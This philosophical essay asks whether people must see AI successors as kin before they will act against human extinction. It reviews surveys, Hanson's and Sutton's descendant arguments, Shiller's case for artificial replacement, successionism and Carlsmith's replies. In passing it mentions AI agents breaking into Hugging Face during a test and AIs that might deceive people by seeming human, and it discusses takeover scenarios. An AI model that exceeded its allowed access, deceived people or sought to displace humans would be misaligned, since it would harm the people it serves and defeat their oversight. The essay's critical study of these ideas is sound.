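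Reasoning about probabilities may also not be what motivates people. Participants in the first American survey most strongly endorsed three reasons for calling extinction bad: all human progress would be lost, we have a duty to protect future generations, and the people who died would suffer. The researchers supplied the list, so participants couldn't choose a reason that wasn't on it. Still, these reasons are familiar, and a person can hold all of them without feeling anything for a machine.

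There are ordinary reasons why such people don't do more. Over 90% of that American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when a later sample rated who could make a meaningful difference, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.8 and typical citizens only 3.0. Someone who thinks only governments can help may do nothing beyond paying taxes. Others may think the end is coming anyway. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes research by the psychologist Matthew Billet, who says that belief in the end of the world is surprisingly common in America and significantly influences how people respond to global threats.

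People don't simply ignore small chances of losing everything. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game in which "extinction" meant losing all one's winnings and any chance to win more. In each of 100 rounds, the risk was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and players could halve it for two pence. They spent more than they should have on the small risks. However, they were spending their own money and didn't have to divert it from other public needs, such as hospitals.

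### Which messages about AI work best

These studies asked about extinction from any cause, and most are several years old. Other studies have tested messages about AI specifically. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group read nothing, while the other participants each read five headlines with short texts about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits.

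Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from problems such as bias and misinformation, as critics often say they do. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale to measure people's view of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, headlines about existential risk raised the rating by about a quarter of a point. But participants still thought the immediate harms were much more likely, whichever headlines they had read. The researchers also asked whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article doesn't report those results, so it provides more evidence about belief than about action.

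In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a group of campaigners and policy researchers argues that warnings of extinction are the wrong way to start a movement (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives three psychological reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It recommends talking about harms that people already worry about. Campaigners could then use the resulting public pressure to win measures such as safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which might also help prevent a catastrophe.

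An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with a modest score. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups, although it did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24.

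This method ranks messages against each other. It doesn't measure how many people would act on the best one, or whether the worst would move nobody. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the top-ranked message may still produce few letters to legislators. The people who ran the test also work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and the result supports the strategy they favour. An independent repetition would be useful, though this is no reason to dismiss the result.

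Their explanation in terms of death is hard to reconcile with some of their own evidence. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The paper also reports that Google searches for AI and suicide rose sharply after news stories about teenagers who had died. Distance seems to explain more. A parent can picture her son talking to a chatbot late at night, but may be unable to picture a machine society taking over the world.

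The test also changes several things at once. A message about children differs from one about existential risk in what people are asked to protect, how soon the harm might come and how likely it seems. Human extinction would kill children too, so someone who is unmoved by "humanity" might still respond to a message that an AI takeover would leave her daughter no future. The low score for existential risk doesn't rule that out. To separate these influences, researchers would have to describe one AI takeover and vary only what it threatens, telling some people about their children, others about human control and others about the species. The six themes did not include human control, although Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

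People have mobilised against a threat to everyone before, when they marched against nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing public opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many still remembered the cities that burned in the Second World War. They may be right. But nobody who marched can have needed to feel kinship with a successor, because nuclear weapons leave none.

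### What public appeals ask people to protect

The best-known appeal about AI and extinction is a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify whose extinction. Nearly every reader will think of human beings, but someone who counted conscious machines as part of humanity could sign it while looking forward to a world with only such machines in it.

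Most people seem to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% did. At the Harvard event in the title, agreement among 89 participants rose from 93% to 96%, though people who attend such an event are probably worried already. It is also easy to agree that something should be *a* priority, as the rankings by Coleman and colleagues suggest.

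Trippenbach and colleagues give "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message too stark to work on most people. Unlike the other appeals, it is about protecting everyone now alive, so people know they are included without having to define humanity. The slogan would be less persuasive to people who expected the danger to come after their deaths, but it doesn't depend on any view of what the machines are like.

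*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, does not contain the words "humanity" or "extinction". The signatories warn that AI may develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they hope for "a dramatically better future". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be used if slowing down ever became necessary.

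This letter is meant to protect human control and a better future, which are both different from survival. If machines took charge but looked after people kindly, people would lose that control, but the 2023 statement would give no reason to object. The letter also doesn't say who the better future is for, so a successionist might sign it to get more time to make sure the machines he hopes for turn out well.

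The letter's vagueness probably helped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises it for not spelling out the full nature of the existential threats, which he says let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The companies' responses were just as broad. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic welcomed agreement on being able to slow development "so society can prepare", and that Sam Altman spoke of giving society time "to harden around these new capability levels". An appeal can evidently gather support without defining who belongs to humanity, as long as people who disagree about that want the same next step.

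Signing an open letter is at least a form of action, and the AI Safety Newsletter reports that one from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence. Nobody seems to have asked the signatories whether they feel any bond with machines, but it would be odd if all of them saw superintelligent machines as kin or allies before asking for a halt to their development. People who have changed careers to work on AI safety have done much more, and Trippenbach and colleagues, who count themselves in that community, say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them.

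### Describing the successors as kin, allies or aliens

The most direct test would describe the same machine successors to different people as kin, allies or outsiders, and then measure what those people were willing to do for humanity. We know of no such experiment. The closest evidence is a survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), in which 72% of Americans agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world. Participants also felt more socially connected to human-like and animal-like AIs than to others. But the survey asked about joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of AIs, not one to protect humanity, and most people didn't want to join. A person might well act on behalf of AIs but not humanity, or the reverse.

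A simple experiment could test this. Three groups would read about a society of machines with the same powers and record of behaviour. The first group would read that the machines had grown up on human books and regarded us as their parents, the second that they had signed a treaty with us, and the third that they were strangers. A fourth group would read a warning about human extinction that didn't mention successors. Everyone would then receive a few pounds and could donate some to an organisation that works to reduce the risk of extinction.

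If the psychological reading is right, the fourth group should keep nearly all of its money. If its members gave as much as anyone else, that would be strong evidence against the reading, whatever the other three groups did. Comparing the group that read about kin with the group that read about strangers would still be useful. The kin group might easily give less, because people who believe that their children will carry on after them have one less reason to fear extinction.

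## Treating machine successors as descendants

People who build AI were calling machines their children long before the machines could do much. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that our "own artificial progeny" would usurp the human race. He starts from the fact that people pass their genes to their offspring, and their knowledge and customs to anyone who will learn them. Culture has grown much faster since the invention of printing, but it still needs people to look after it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argues, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". He seems to have found this more hopeful than sad. He observes that when people die, much of what they learned is lost, though their genes usually survive in their relatives.

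Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected robots to reach the level of reptiles in the 2000s and to reason like humans in the 2030s. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, he wrote, depending on one's point of view. He expected robot companies to make nearly everything by about 2050, and taxes on them to fund a pension for most people, eventually from birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Moravec thought there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because people can build a robot to enjoy it. Evidently, someone can call a machine humanity's progeny without planning to treat it as most parents would treat a child.

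Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, also wrote about "mind children". In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he imagined that they would think a million times faster than we do. Both men may have meant the phrase figuratively. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, means it literally.

### Hanson's argument

In his Quillette essay, Hanson argues roughly as follows:

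- Our "genes" are whatever parts of us shape our own behaviour and that of our descendants. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
- People are giving AIs many of these cultural genes, such as laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty. AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build, so AIs are our descendants.
- Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. It also favours wariness of strange and powerful rivals, but a rival has to exist at the same time as we do.
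- Human-level AIs do not exist yet. They are therefore descendants and not rivals, and anyone whose instincts tell them to fight these AIs for being strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

The argument depends on an unusual meaning of "gene". *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about the evolution of ideas, objects that Hanson confuses different lines of inheritance. Machines may inherit our *memes*, the ideas and habits that people copy from each other, but they won't inherit our DNA unless somebody goes to great trouble to preserve it. A human being carries many lines of inheritance, including those of gut bacteria, and what helps one may destroy another. According to the post, people who protest against machines replacing them are objecting to competition from another lineage, and they are not mistaken to do so.

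Hanson answers critics of this kind in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* He says that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. That theory covers anything that tends to cause similar things in the future, and evolution through DNA is only a special case. By his definition, if you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, those are technically your descendants, and so are the novels that other people write under the influence of yours.

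Hanson is entitled to use "descendant" broadly enough to include pebbles, but nobody has a reason to be kind to a pebble, so being a descendant isn't enough to make something worth favouring. He recognises this, and says the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit more of our features, most need our support, least hurt our other descendants and seem most likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these criteria.

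But our human grandchildren are also our descendants, by anyone's definition, and a machine society that killed them or pushed them aside would hurt them about as much as possible. A superintelligence would also need our support much less than a baby does. So by Hanson's own list, we should indulge AIs only if they are not too dangerous, and he and his opponents already disagreed about whether they are.

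How much AIs inherit from us is partly an empirical question. Systems that learn from human writing pick up a great deal of human culture. But a system may learn to write a moving letter to a friend without valuing friendship, and this gap is what concerns people who worry about misaligned AI. Machines could also inherit parts of our culture that we would rather not pass on, such as the conquest of other peoples.

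It is also unclear whether later machines would keep the features the first ones had. Hanson says only that AIs will *tend* to hand these features down. If AIs compete with each other, the features that survive will be those that help an AI to spread, and these may not include laughter and liberty. In 2023, Hanson took some comfort in the fact that people monitor AI agents and test them in great detail. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Testing now looks less reassuring than it did, although those agents showed no sign of aiming to kill anyone.

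Even if AIs are our descendants, it isn't obvious why anyone should care which instincts natural selection favours. Selection would favour men who donated to sperm banks every day. A man who doesn't is making an evolutionary mistake of the kind Hanson has in mind, but nobody thinks he has done anything wrong. In Bernard Williams's terms, the argument gives an internal reason only to people who already want their traits to spread as widely as possible, whatever else happens, and very few people want that.

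Hanson also argues that future AIs are not rivals because they don't exist yet. He supports this with a story about people who want to stop anyone from settling in space, but he concedes that it might make sense to promote one's own side once Earth people and space people both exist. He adds that some hostility might make sense even now for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's.

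Most parents will have human grandchildren, who will probably be less suited to a world run by machines than the machines are. Neither those grandchildren nor the machines of 2080 exist today, but they will exist at the same time. Hanson accuses his opponents of favouring their own generation over future ones. That charge doesn't apply to a grandmother who wants to keep her grandchildren safe from the machines, because she is favouring one future group over another.

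### Whether parental feeling carries over

People who accept Hanson's definition may still feel nothing for their artificial descendants. One commenter on his post said that people rarely care about descendants as such, but are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. Another said that biology and tradition have taught many of us to care about having human descendants, and that calling machines descendants doesn't extend that feeling to them. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) calls parents' attitudes to their children "messy, hormonal, and very much organic". Most people don't worry much about octopuses, even though they are very intelligent, and the article suggests that if we want to treat robots as our progeny, we should give them expressive faces and only four limbs.

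Biology can't fully explain parental love, because adoptive parents love children who have none of their DNA, and a sperm donor may feel nothing for a child who has half of his. This partly supports Hanson, since it shows that parental love doesn't need genes in the ordinary sense. But adoptive parents usually love a child because they have looked after it, often from a time when it was small and helpless, and not because it has inherited their habits. Someone who had brought up a machine in this way might well love it too. A society of machines that grew up in data centres would have had no such upbringing, and almost nobody would have played any part in raising them.

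Another difficulty with calling AIs "our" children is that a few people at a handful of companies make them, and most of humanity had no say in the matter. Hanson's theory suggests a possible answer, which is that influence is enough to make someone an ancestor, so anyone whose writing helped to train an AI counts as one. But each person's influence is tiny, hardly anybody meant to have it, and people who have never published anything have less of it than a prolific blogger. This kind of influence also doesn't make someone a parent, just as a teacher doesn't become her pupil's mother because he picks up some of her favourite expressions.

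Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that we can call AIs our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified. "It's our choice", he said, although he found it odd that people could hold a view so strongly and yet be free to choose it.

If Sutton is right, Hanson is wrong to treat kinship with AIs as a fact that our instincts have overlooked. But a choice needs reasons. Sutton's main one seems to be that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, so we may as well think positively about it. He gives four steps:

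- No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but they establish much less than they may seem to. Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans as well as machines, and he says the outcome could be good or bad. Someone who believed every step could still try to ensure that the augmented humans prevailed. People can also overcome their lack of a unified view, at least on a particular danger, as countries with little else in common did when they agreed to ban biological weapons.

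Patel replied to the idea of kinship by pointing out that the Nazis were human. If we knew the next generation would be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing them power, however closely related to us they were. He suggested that we treat AI as sensible parents treat children. They don't plan a daughter's career, but they try to raise her to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton wondered whether there were any universal values to teach, but he agreed that we might teach general principles. He added that people should seek change that is voluntary rather than imposed.

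That last point matters more than he may have intended, because a machine takeover would impose an enormous change on people who had never agreed to it. Sutton sounds less cautious elsewhere. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a press article in which he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they do lock up medicines and take away car keys, and they may call the police if a grown son becomes violent, all without ceasing to love him. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He may be right, but people usually object to murder for reasons that have nothing to do with DNA.

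### What makers owe to the minds they make

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also compares AIs to children, but for a different reason. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) discuss AIs that can reason about as well as people and feel joy and suffering as people do. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any relevant respect, so they would deserve similar consideration.

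Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties are relevant to moral status. To support this, they imagine replacing a person's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that contribute to her mind in exactly the same way. It is hard to believe that she would lose any of her rights at any single replacement, yet she would end up wholly artificial. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue will reply that the parts could not do the same job. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue only that such an AI is possible, not that anyone will ever build one.

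They also consider whether it would matter less to kill an AI that had a backup copy. They answer that some possible AIs would be as unique and fragile as we are, but they admit that copying might make a difference. If a being were to split into five nearly identical ones and one of them died ten minutes later, this would seem less tragic than the death of someone who had never split.

The argument so far gives machines and human strangers equal claims on us. The comparison with children is based on the fact that humans would have made the machines. MIT Technology Review quotes Schwitzgebel as saying that if we create conscious robots, we are "substantially responsible for their welfare". Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that we would probably owe such AIs more than we ordinarily owe human strangers, and that our obligations would resemble those of a parent to a child or a god to its creatures.

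Hanson considers machines our kin because of what they inherit from us, whereas Schwitzgebel bases the duty to them on what their makers did. On Schwitzgebel's view, a machine that could suffer would have a claim on the company that built it even if it had learned nothing from human culture. A machine that had absorbed all of human culture but felt nothing might have no claim at all. Most people have made no machines, but this doesn't undermine his view, because it means only that the company owes the machine more than a passer-by does.

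None of this supports letting machines replace us. Parents owe their children care, an education and increasing freedom as they grow up, but not their own lives, let alone other people's. If a machine deserves the same consideration as a human being, it still has no more right to kill people than a human being has. Someone who can't look after a child properly has a reason not to have one, and makers of machines may have the same reason. One of the two design principles that Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend is to avoid creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) explains that if we treat such AIs as persons, we may make real sacrifices for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, and if we don't, we may be doing them grievous wrong.

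In an emergency, parental duties could still conflict with protecting human beings. If makers' duties are like those of parents, perhaps an engineer would be permitted to save her conscious robot before a human stranger. But that wouldn't entitle her to kill anyone for the robot's sake, any more than a mother is entitled to kill for her child's.

Voting is more difficult. If machines could copy themselves a billion times and every copy had a vote, people who felt a duty to treat them fairly could end up giving them control of the government. To avoid this, people would have to accept the machines' claim to decent treatment but reject any claim to rule, and it isn't obvious how to justify that for beings who are otherwise our equals.

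### When successors become substitutes

Some people think having artificial children is a reason to stop having human ones. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, and that leaving out human vices such as cruelty and bias will be comparatively easy. He argues that we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so with relatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will be born or built.

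Most people already accept a similar principle about harm. They think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though many of those who suffered would never have been born if we had acted otherwise, and so would not individually be worse off. Shiller argues that our choice must therefore be wrong because it leads to a lower level of well-being than we could have chosen. But if we should avoid lowering that level, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to raise it. He adds that most large policies do some harm in the distant future, and that we could hardly adopt any of them if the benefits didn't count.

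Shiller next borrows an idea from Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller applies this to the choice between human and artificial children, and argues that if the artificial ones would live much better and use fewer resources, we should choose them and, in time, "engineer the extinction of the human race".

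Under his proposal, each generation could be smaller than the one before, without force or suicide, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He thinks replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but he does not say that people who went on having babies would be doing wrong.

If we think of the machines as our children, choosing between human and machine successors looks like an ordinary decision about what sort of child to have. Otherwise, it is more like a couple's choice between starting a family and leaving their house to talented strangers. The strangers might make much better use of the house, but that hardly seems a reason not to have a baby. A believer in Shiller's principle might reply that it should matter more to us than it does. But then he would have to ask a great deal of ordinary parents too, and the comparison with choosing a child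 would no longer support his argument.

The same idea makes our loss look small. Shiller may be right that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, but those who had wanted to raise a human child would still lose that chance, as people do in Scheffler's infertile world.

Shiller considers the objection that human beings add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could always keep a token number of humans in small communities. Keeping those humans would at least avoid extinction, but it comes close to Finneron-Burns's *Last Man Standing*, in which a few people survive and humanity is arguably over.

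Shiller admits that one could read his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know we had created artificial minds. He could also have questioned his assumption about vices. If alignment is as hard as Dung and others believe, "deeply caring" machines will not be comparatively easy to build, and we might give up our future for machines much worse than those he describes.

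Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) make a more modest proposal. In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler describes their artificial successors as an insurance policy. On this view, human extinction would be a tragedy, but if runaway climate change or a lethal pandemic were about to wipe us out, it would be better to have successors ready than to leave none.

Erler worries that this accepts extinction too quickly, since the same effort might go into preventing it. The policy also offers poor protection against a rogue superintelligence, which might want the successors' computers for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be able to resist it. Erler answers that if we had friendly AI strong enough to protect our successors from a rogue machine, we would expect it to be able to protect us as well.

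They also suggest that the rogue machine might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. Erler finds this unlikely, because in the usual scenarios the machine is a powerful tool that feels nothing and pursues a badly specified goal. In an example he takes from Stuart Russell, the machine gives everyone cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible.

Even carefully designed successors might not be conscious, and Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for this. If the psychological approach is right, and a machine could carry on our memories, beliefs and desires without experiencing anything, we might survive human extinction as unconscious machines. Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we played the piano superbly throughout. He thinks the case for creating successors is much stronger if they are conscious.

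People who came to think of machine successors as family might find the prospect of human extinction easier to live with and so do less to prevent it, much as insurance can make people careless. Lavazza and Vilaça clearly don't intend this.

Some people already find it easy to see machine successors as descendants. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. He asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences better than any of ours. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter over drinks that "on the cosmic level" he was okay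 with humans not surviving at all, because human writing had trained the AIs and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

This effect matters most for the claim that people must see machine successors as kin before they will protect humanity. The researcher apparently saw the machines as carrying on from us, and he was less concerned about human extinction than almost anyone. This is weak evidence, because he is only one person and may have stopped worrying first and found the reason afterwards. Some of the other guests at the hotel disagreed with him. They wanted to merge with machines, and so hoped to keep some version of humanity going.

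Vox calls successionism "not a fringe view" and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event. But when a former congressman there defended treating AI as a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Faggella's argument requires the successor to be worthy, but not to be kin, so even a successionist has a reason to oppose most of the machines that might take over. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions several traits that would make AIs more acceptable successors, including consciousness, art, curiosity, and being clearly distinct individuals instead of a hive mind. An interest in science may be a poor sign of art or curiosity, since a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics to make more of them.

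Putting AIs in charge is also different from letting them replace us. *Against Against Handover*, on the same blog, distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the view that humans should put their own interests first but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. The essay suggests that just as we will let robots collect the rubbish if they do it better than people, we could let AIs replace legislators. A handoverist can think of the AI as a public servant and feel no kinship with it. But people might be unable to dismiss the AI if it stopped serving them, and they would then have made way for a successor without meaning to.

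### Why successionism spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why successionism, the idea that AI should replace us, appeals to people, leaving aside whether it is true. He thinks AI progress creates painful inner conflict. Most people building powerful AI know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad that machines may soon outdo them at everything they are proud of, or dread extinction, or have always believed that technology makes life better. Ideas that relieve such conflict tend to spread, and successionism relieves it very well because it presents the disaster as a triumph and the people who bring it about as heroes.

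According to Kulveit, people put successionism together from existing ideas. Some make humanity look worthless, some make its end look inevitable, and some make its successor look legitimate. The last group includes the idea that AIs are our children and should naturally inherit the world from us, for which he quotes Moravec and Sutton as examples. He adds that AIs can now spread such ideas themselves. Chatbots that claim to be conscious or form close bonds with their users may lead people to protect them, and they often talk of partnership between humans and machines.

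The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements of who holds these views or how they came to hold them. He also says that people more often relieve the tension by telling themselves that the risk isn't very high, or that it is better for the good guys to get there first, than by adopting successionism. One could test his explanation by following people who take jobs at AI companies and seeing whether those who feel the conflict most are the most likely to become successionists.

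Even a correct explanation of how successionism spreads wouldn't show that it is false, because a belief people hold for comfort can still be true. Kulveit calls successionism "both false and dangerous", but he knows that his account doesn't establish this. One commenter complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same essay about the spread of AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some overlapping concerns about ideas of AI doom and had made notes on them.

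His explanation does give us a reason to ask for evidence when AI developers say that their machines will be worthy heirs, since they have a motive for believing it. Hanson's suggestion that fear of AI comes from an ancient instinct likewise gives us a reason to check that fear against the evidence. It doesn't discredit the fear, because parents' love for their babies also comes from an ancient instinct and we don't think less of it for that reason.

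Kulveit argues against successionism only in an appendix. He says that humans are nowhere near as wise as they could become, and that humanity should improve itself and then think the question over before it ever hands over to something else. He suspects successionists of defending the mild claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good. He also points out that most humans want their children, meaning human children, to inherit the future.

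## Treating machines as outsiders

People who don't accept that machines are our children often think of them as another species. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays about how to treat minds unlike our own, says he often uses what he calls the "second species" argument when he has only two sentences to explain the danger of AI. The argument is that highly capable AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary.

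Sometimes he adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Few people dislike chimpanzees, but people have cleared much of their forest for timber and land. What happens to chimpanzees now depends mostly on what humans want, and humans are usually thinking about other things. A machine successor could put us in the same position without hating us.

Carlsmith admits that the argument is very far from airtight. Chimpanzees had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people are building the AIs and can try to give them goals compatible with human interests. When he has more time to make the argument, he adds that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, we won't be able to stop them. The likelihood of such a conflict depends on how AIs turn out, which we can't learn from the comparison with species.

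The argument leaves open whether the machines have inner lives. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted them, talked to them and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to expect them to feel the same about him. A man who helped clean up the site said that Treadwell had acted as if he were working with people in bear costumes. Carlsmith adds that AIs really will wear human costumes, because developers train them to seem human and because AIs may gain something by seeming more like kin than they are.

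He also complains that talk of AIs that only want to make paperclips encourages us to imagine being killed by a factory. The killer might be conscious. Enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, and people have fought them anyway. In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith said that AIs can be alien and worthy of respect and still kill you as brutally as a bear would. So people can treat machines as outsiders, by refusing to trust them with power, while granting that the machines have moral status.

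### Hanson's charge of prejudice

Robin Hanson thinks much of this fear is prejudice. He wrote *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* after more than a dozen conversations about AI risk with people of varied opinions. The best single explanation he found for their disagreements is that some people "other" the AIs more, meaning that they feel more partial to humans in a contest between us and them. People partial to their own race or nation tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and to suppose that outsiders are all alike. Hanson sees the same pattern in those most partial to humans, who expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt, and who put a lower moral value on anything AIs might experience.

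Hanson's evidence is that these opinions tend to go together, which he says would be hard to explain if partiality weren't an important cause. But they could also go together because of beliefs about how AI works. Someone who believes that developers have little control over what an AI ends up wanting will expect it to be strange, deceptive and hard to restrain, even if she feels no special loyalty to human beings. Hanson himself says that seeing large differences can also lead people to treat AIs as outsiders, and he is reporting an impression from conversations. To test his explanation, researchers would have to measure people's loyalty to humanity separately from their beliefs about how AI works.

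Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge roughly as follows:

- People fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
- Neither of these differences is real.
- So the greater fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

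Carlsmith doesn't dispute the first step, which describes what many people think, but he denies that fearing someone for being different is always a vice. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, then Bob is different from you, and you would be right to fear for your children if he gains power. People have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones, which is a reason to be careful. But every ethical view treats some things differently from others, or it couldn't explain why we may own a laptop but not a slave.

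He adds that the best-known people who fear AI, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, don't care what a mind is made of and would gladly value a machine's happiness, so it would be unfair to accuse them of favouring biological minds. The accusation might be fairer if made against the many survey participants who thought an ant was more sentient than Emma, the artificial colleague, because she wasn't biological.

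The second step is the important one, and Hanson defends it separately for violence and for values. On violence, he argues that companies will build AIs to fill jobs humans do now, so AIs will think and act roughly as humans do. He also thinks law and competition do more than goodwill to keep the peace among people today, and that they will restrain AIs too. Carlsmith replies that Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have human values. An embezzler, for example, can fit well into an office for years. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans will still restrain AIs once AIs have most of the hard power, since somebody has to be able to enforce those laws.

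Hanson answers that human descendants could revolt too. They might deceive an older generation about their intentions, then take its property and perhaps kill its members. Nobody can rule this out, but human generations have succeeded each other thousands of times without one exterminating its parents, and AIs have no such record.

Hanson's argument about values is harder to answer. He says that human values have changed enormously over history, that reason had only a modest influence on the changes, and that even without AI our descendants would eventually have values very different from ours. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us if they thought it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have explained to him why it is wrong. If so, preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

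Hanson can't tell this comforting story, because he thinks reason had little to do with the change. He thinks the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after they had understood everything. Nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, so our being glad that the Greeks didn't make us more Greek doesn't answer the worry. Carlsmith points out that even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad to have their values. So if Hanson is right about human values, that may be a reason to worry more about future people, but it isn't obviously a reason to worry less about AIs.

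Even if AIs and future humans were equally dangerous, favouring the humans need not be arbitrary. A person might favour them out of the loyalty that Williams defends, or because she wants to conserve the human race. Hanson would have to show that these are bad reasons, and showing that the machines are safe would not be enough.

### When other people fail the test

Many people who want to keep machines from controlling the future say that the machines would have the wrong values. Yudkowsky's well-known argument for this is that value is *fragile*. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes his claim that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky imagines minds that share all our values except our dislike of boredom. They might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. If they didn't care about contact with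 reality, they might put everyone into a convincing simulation.

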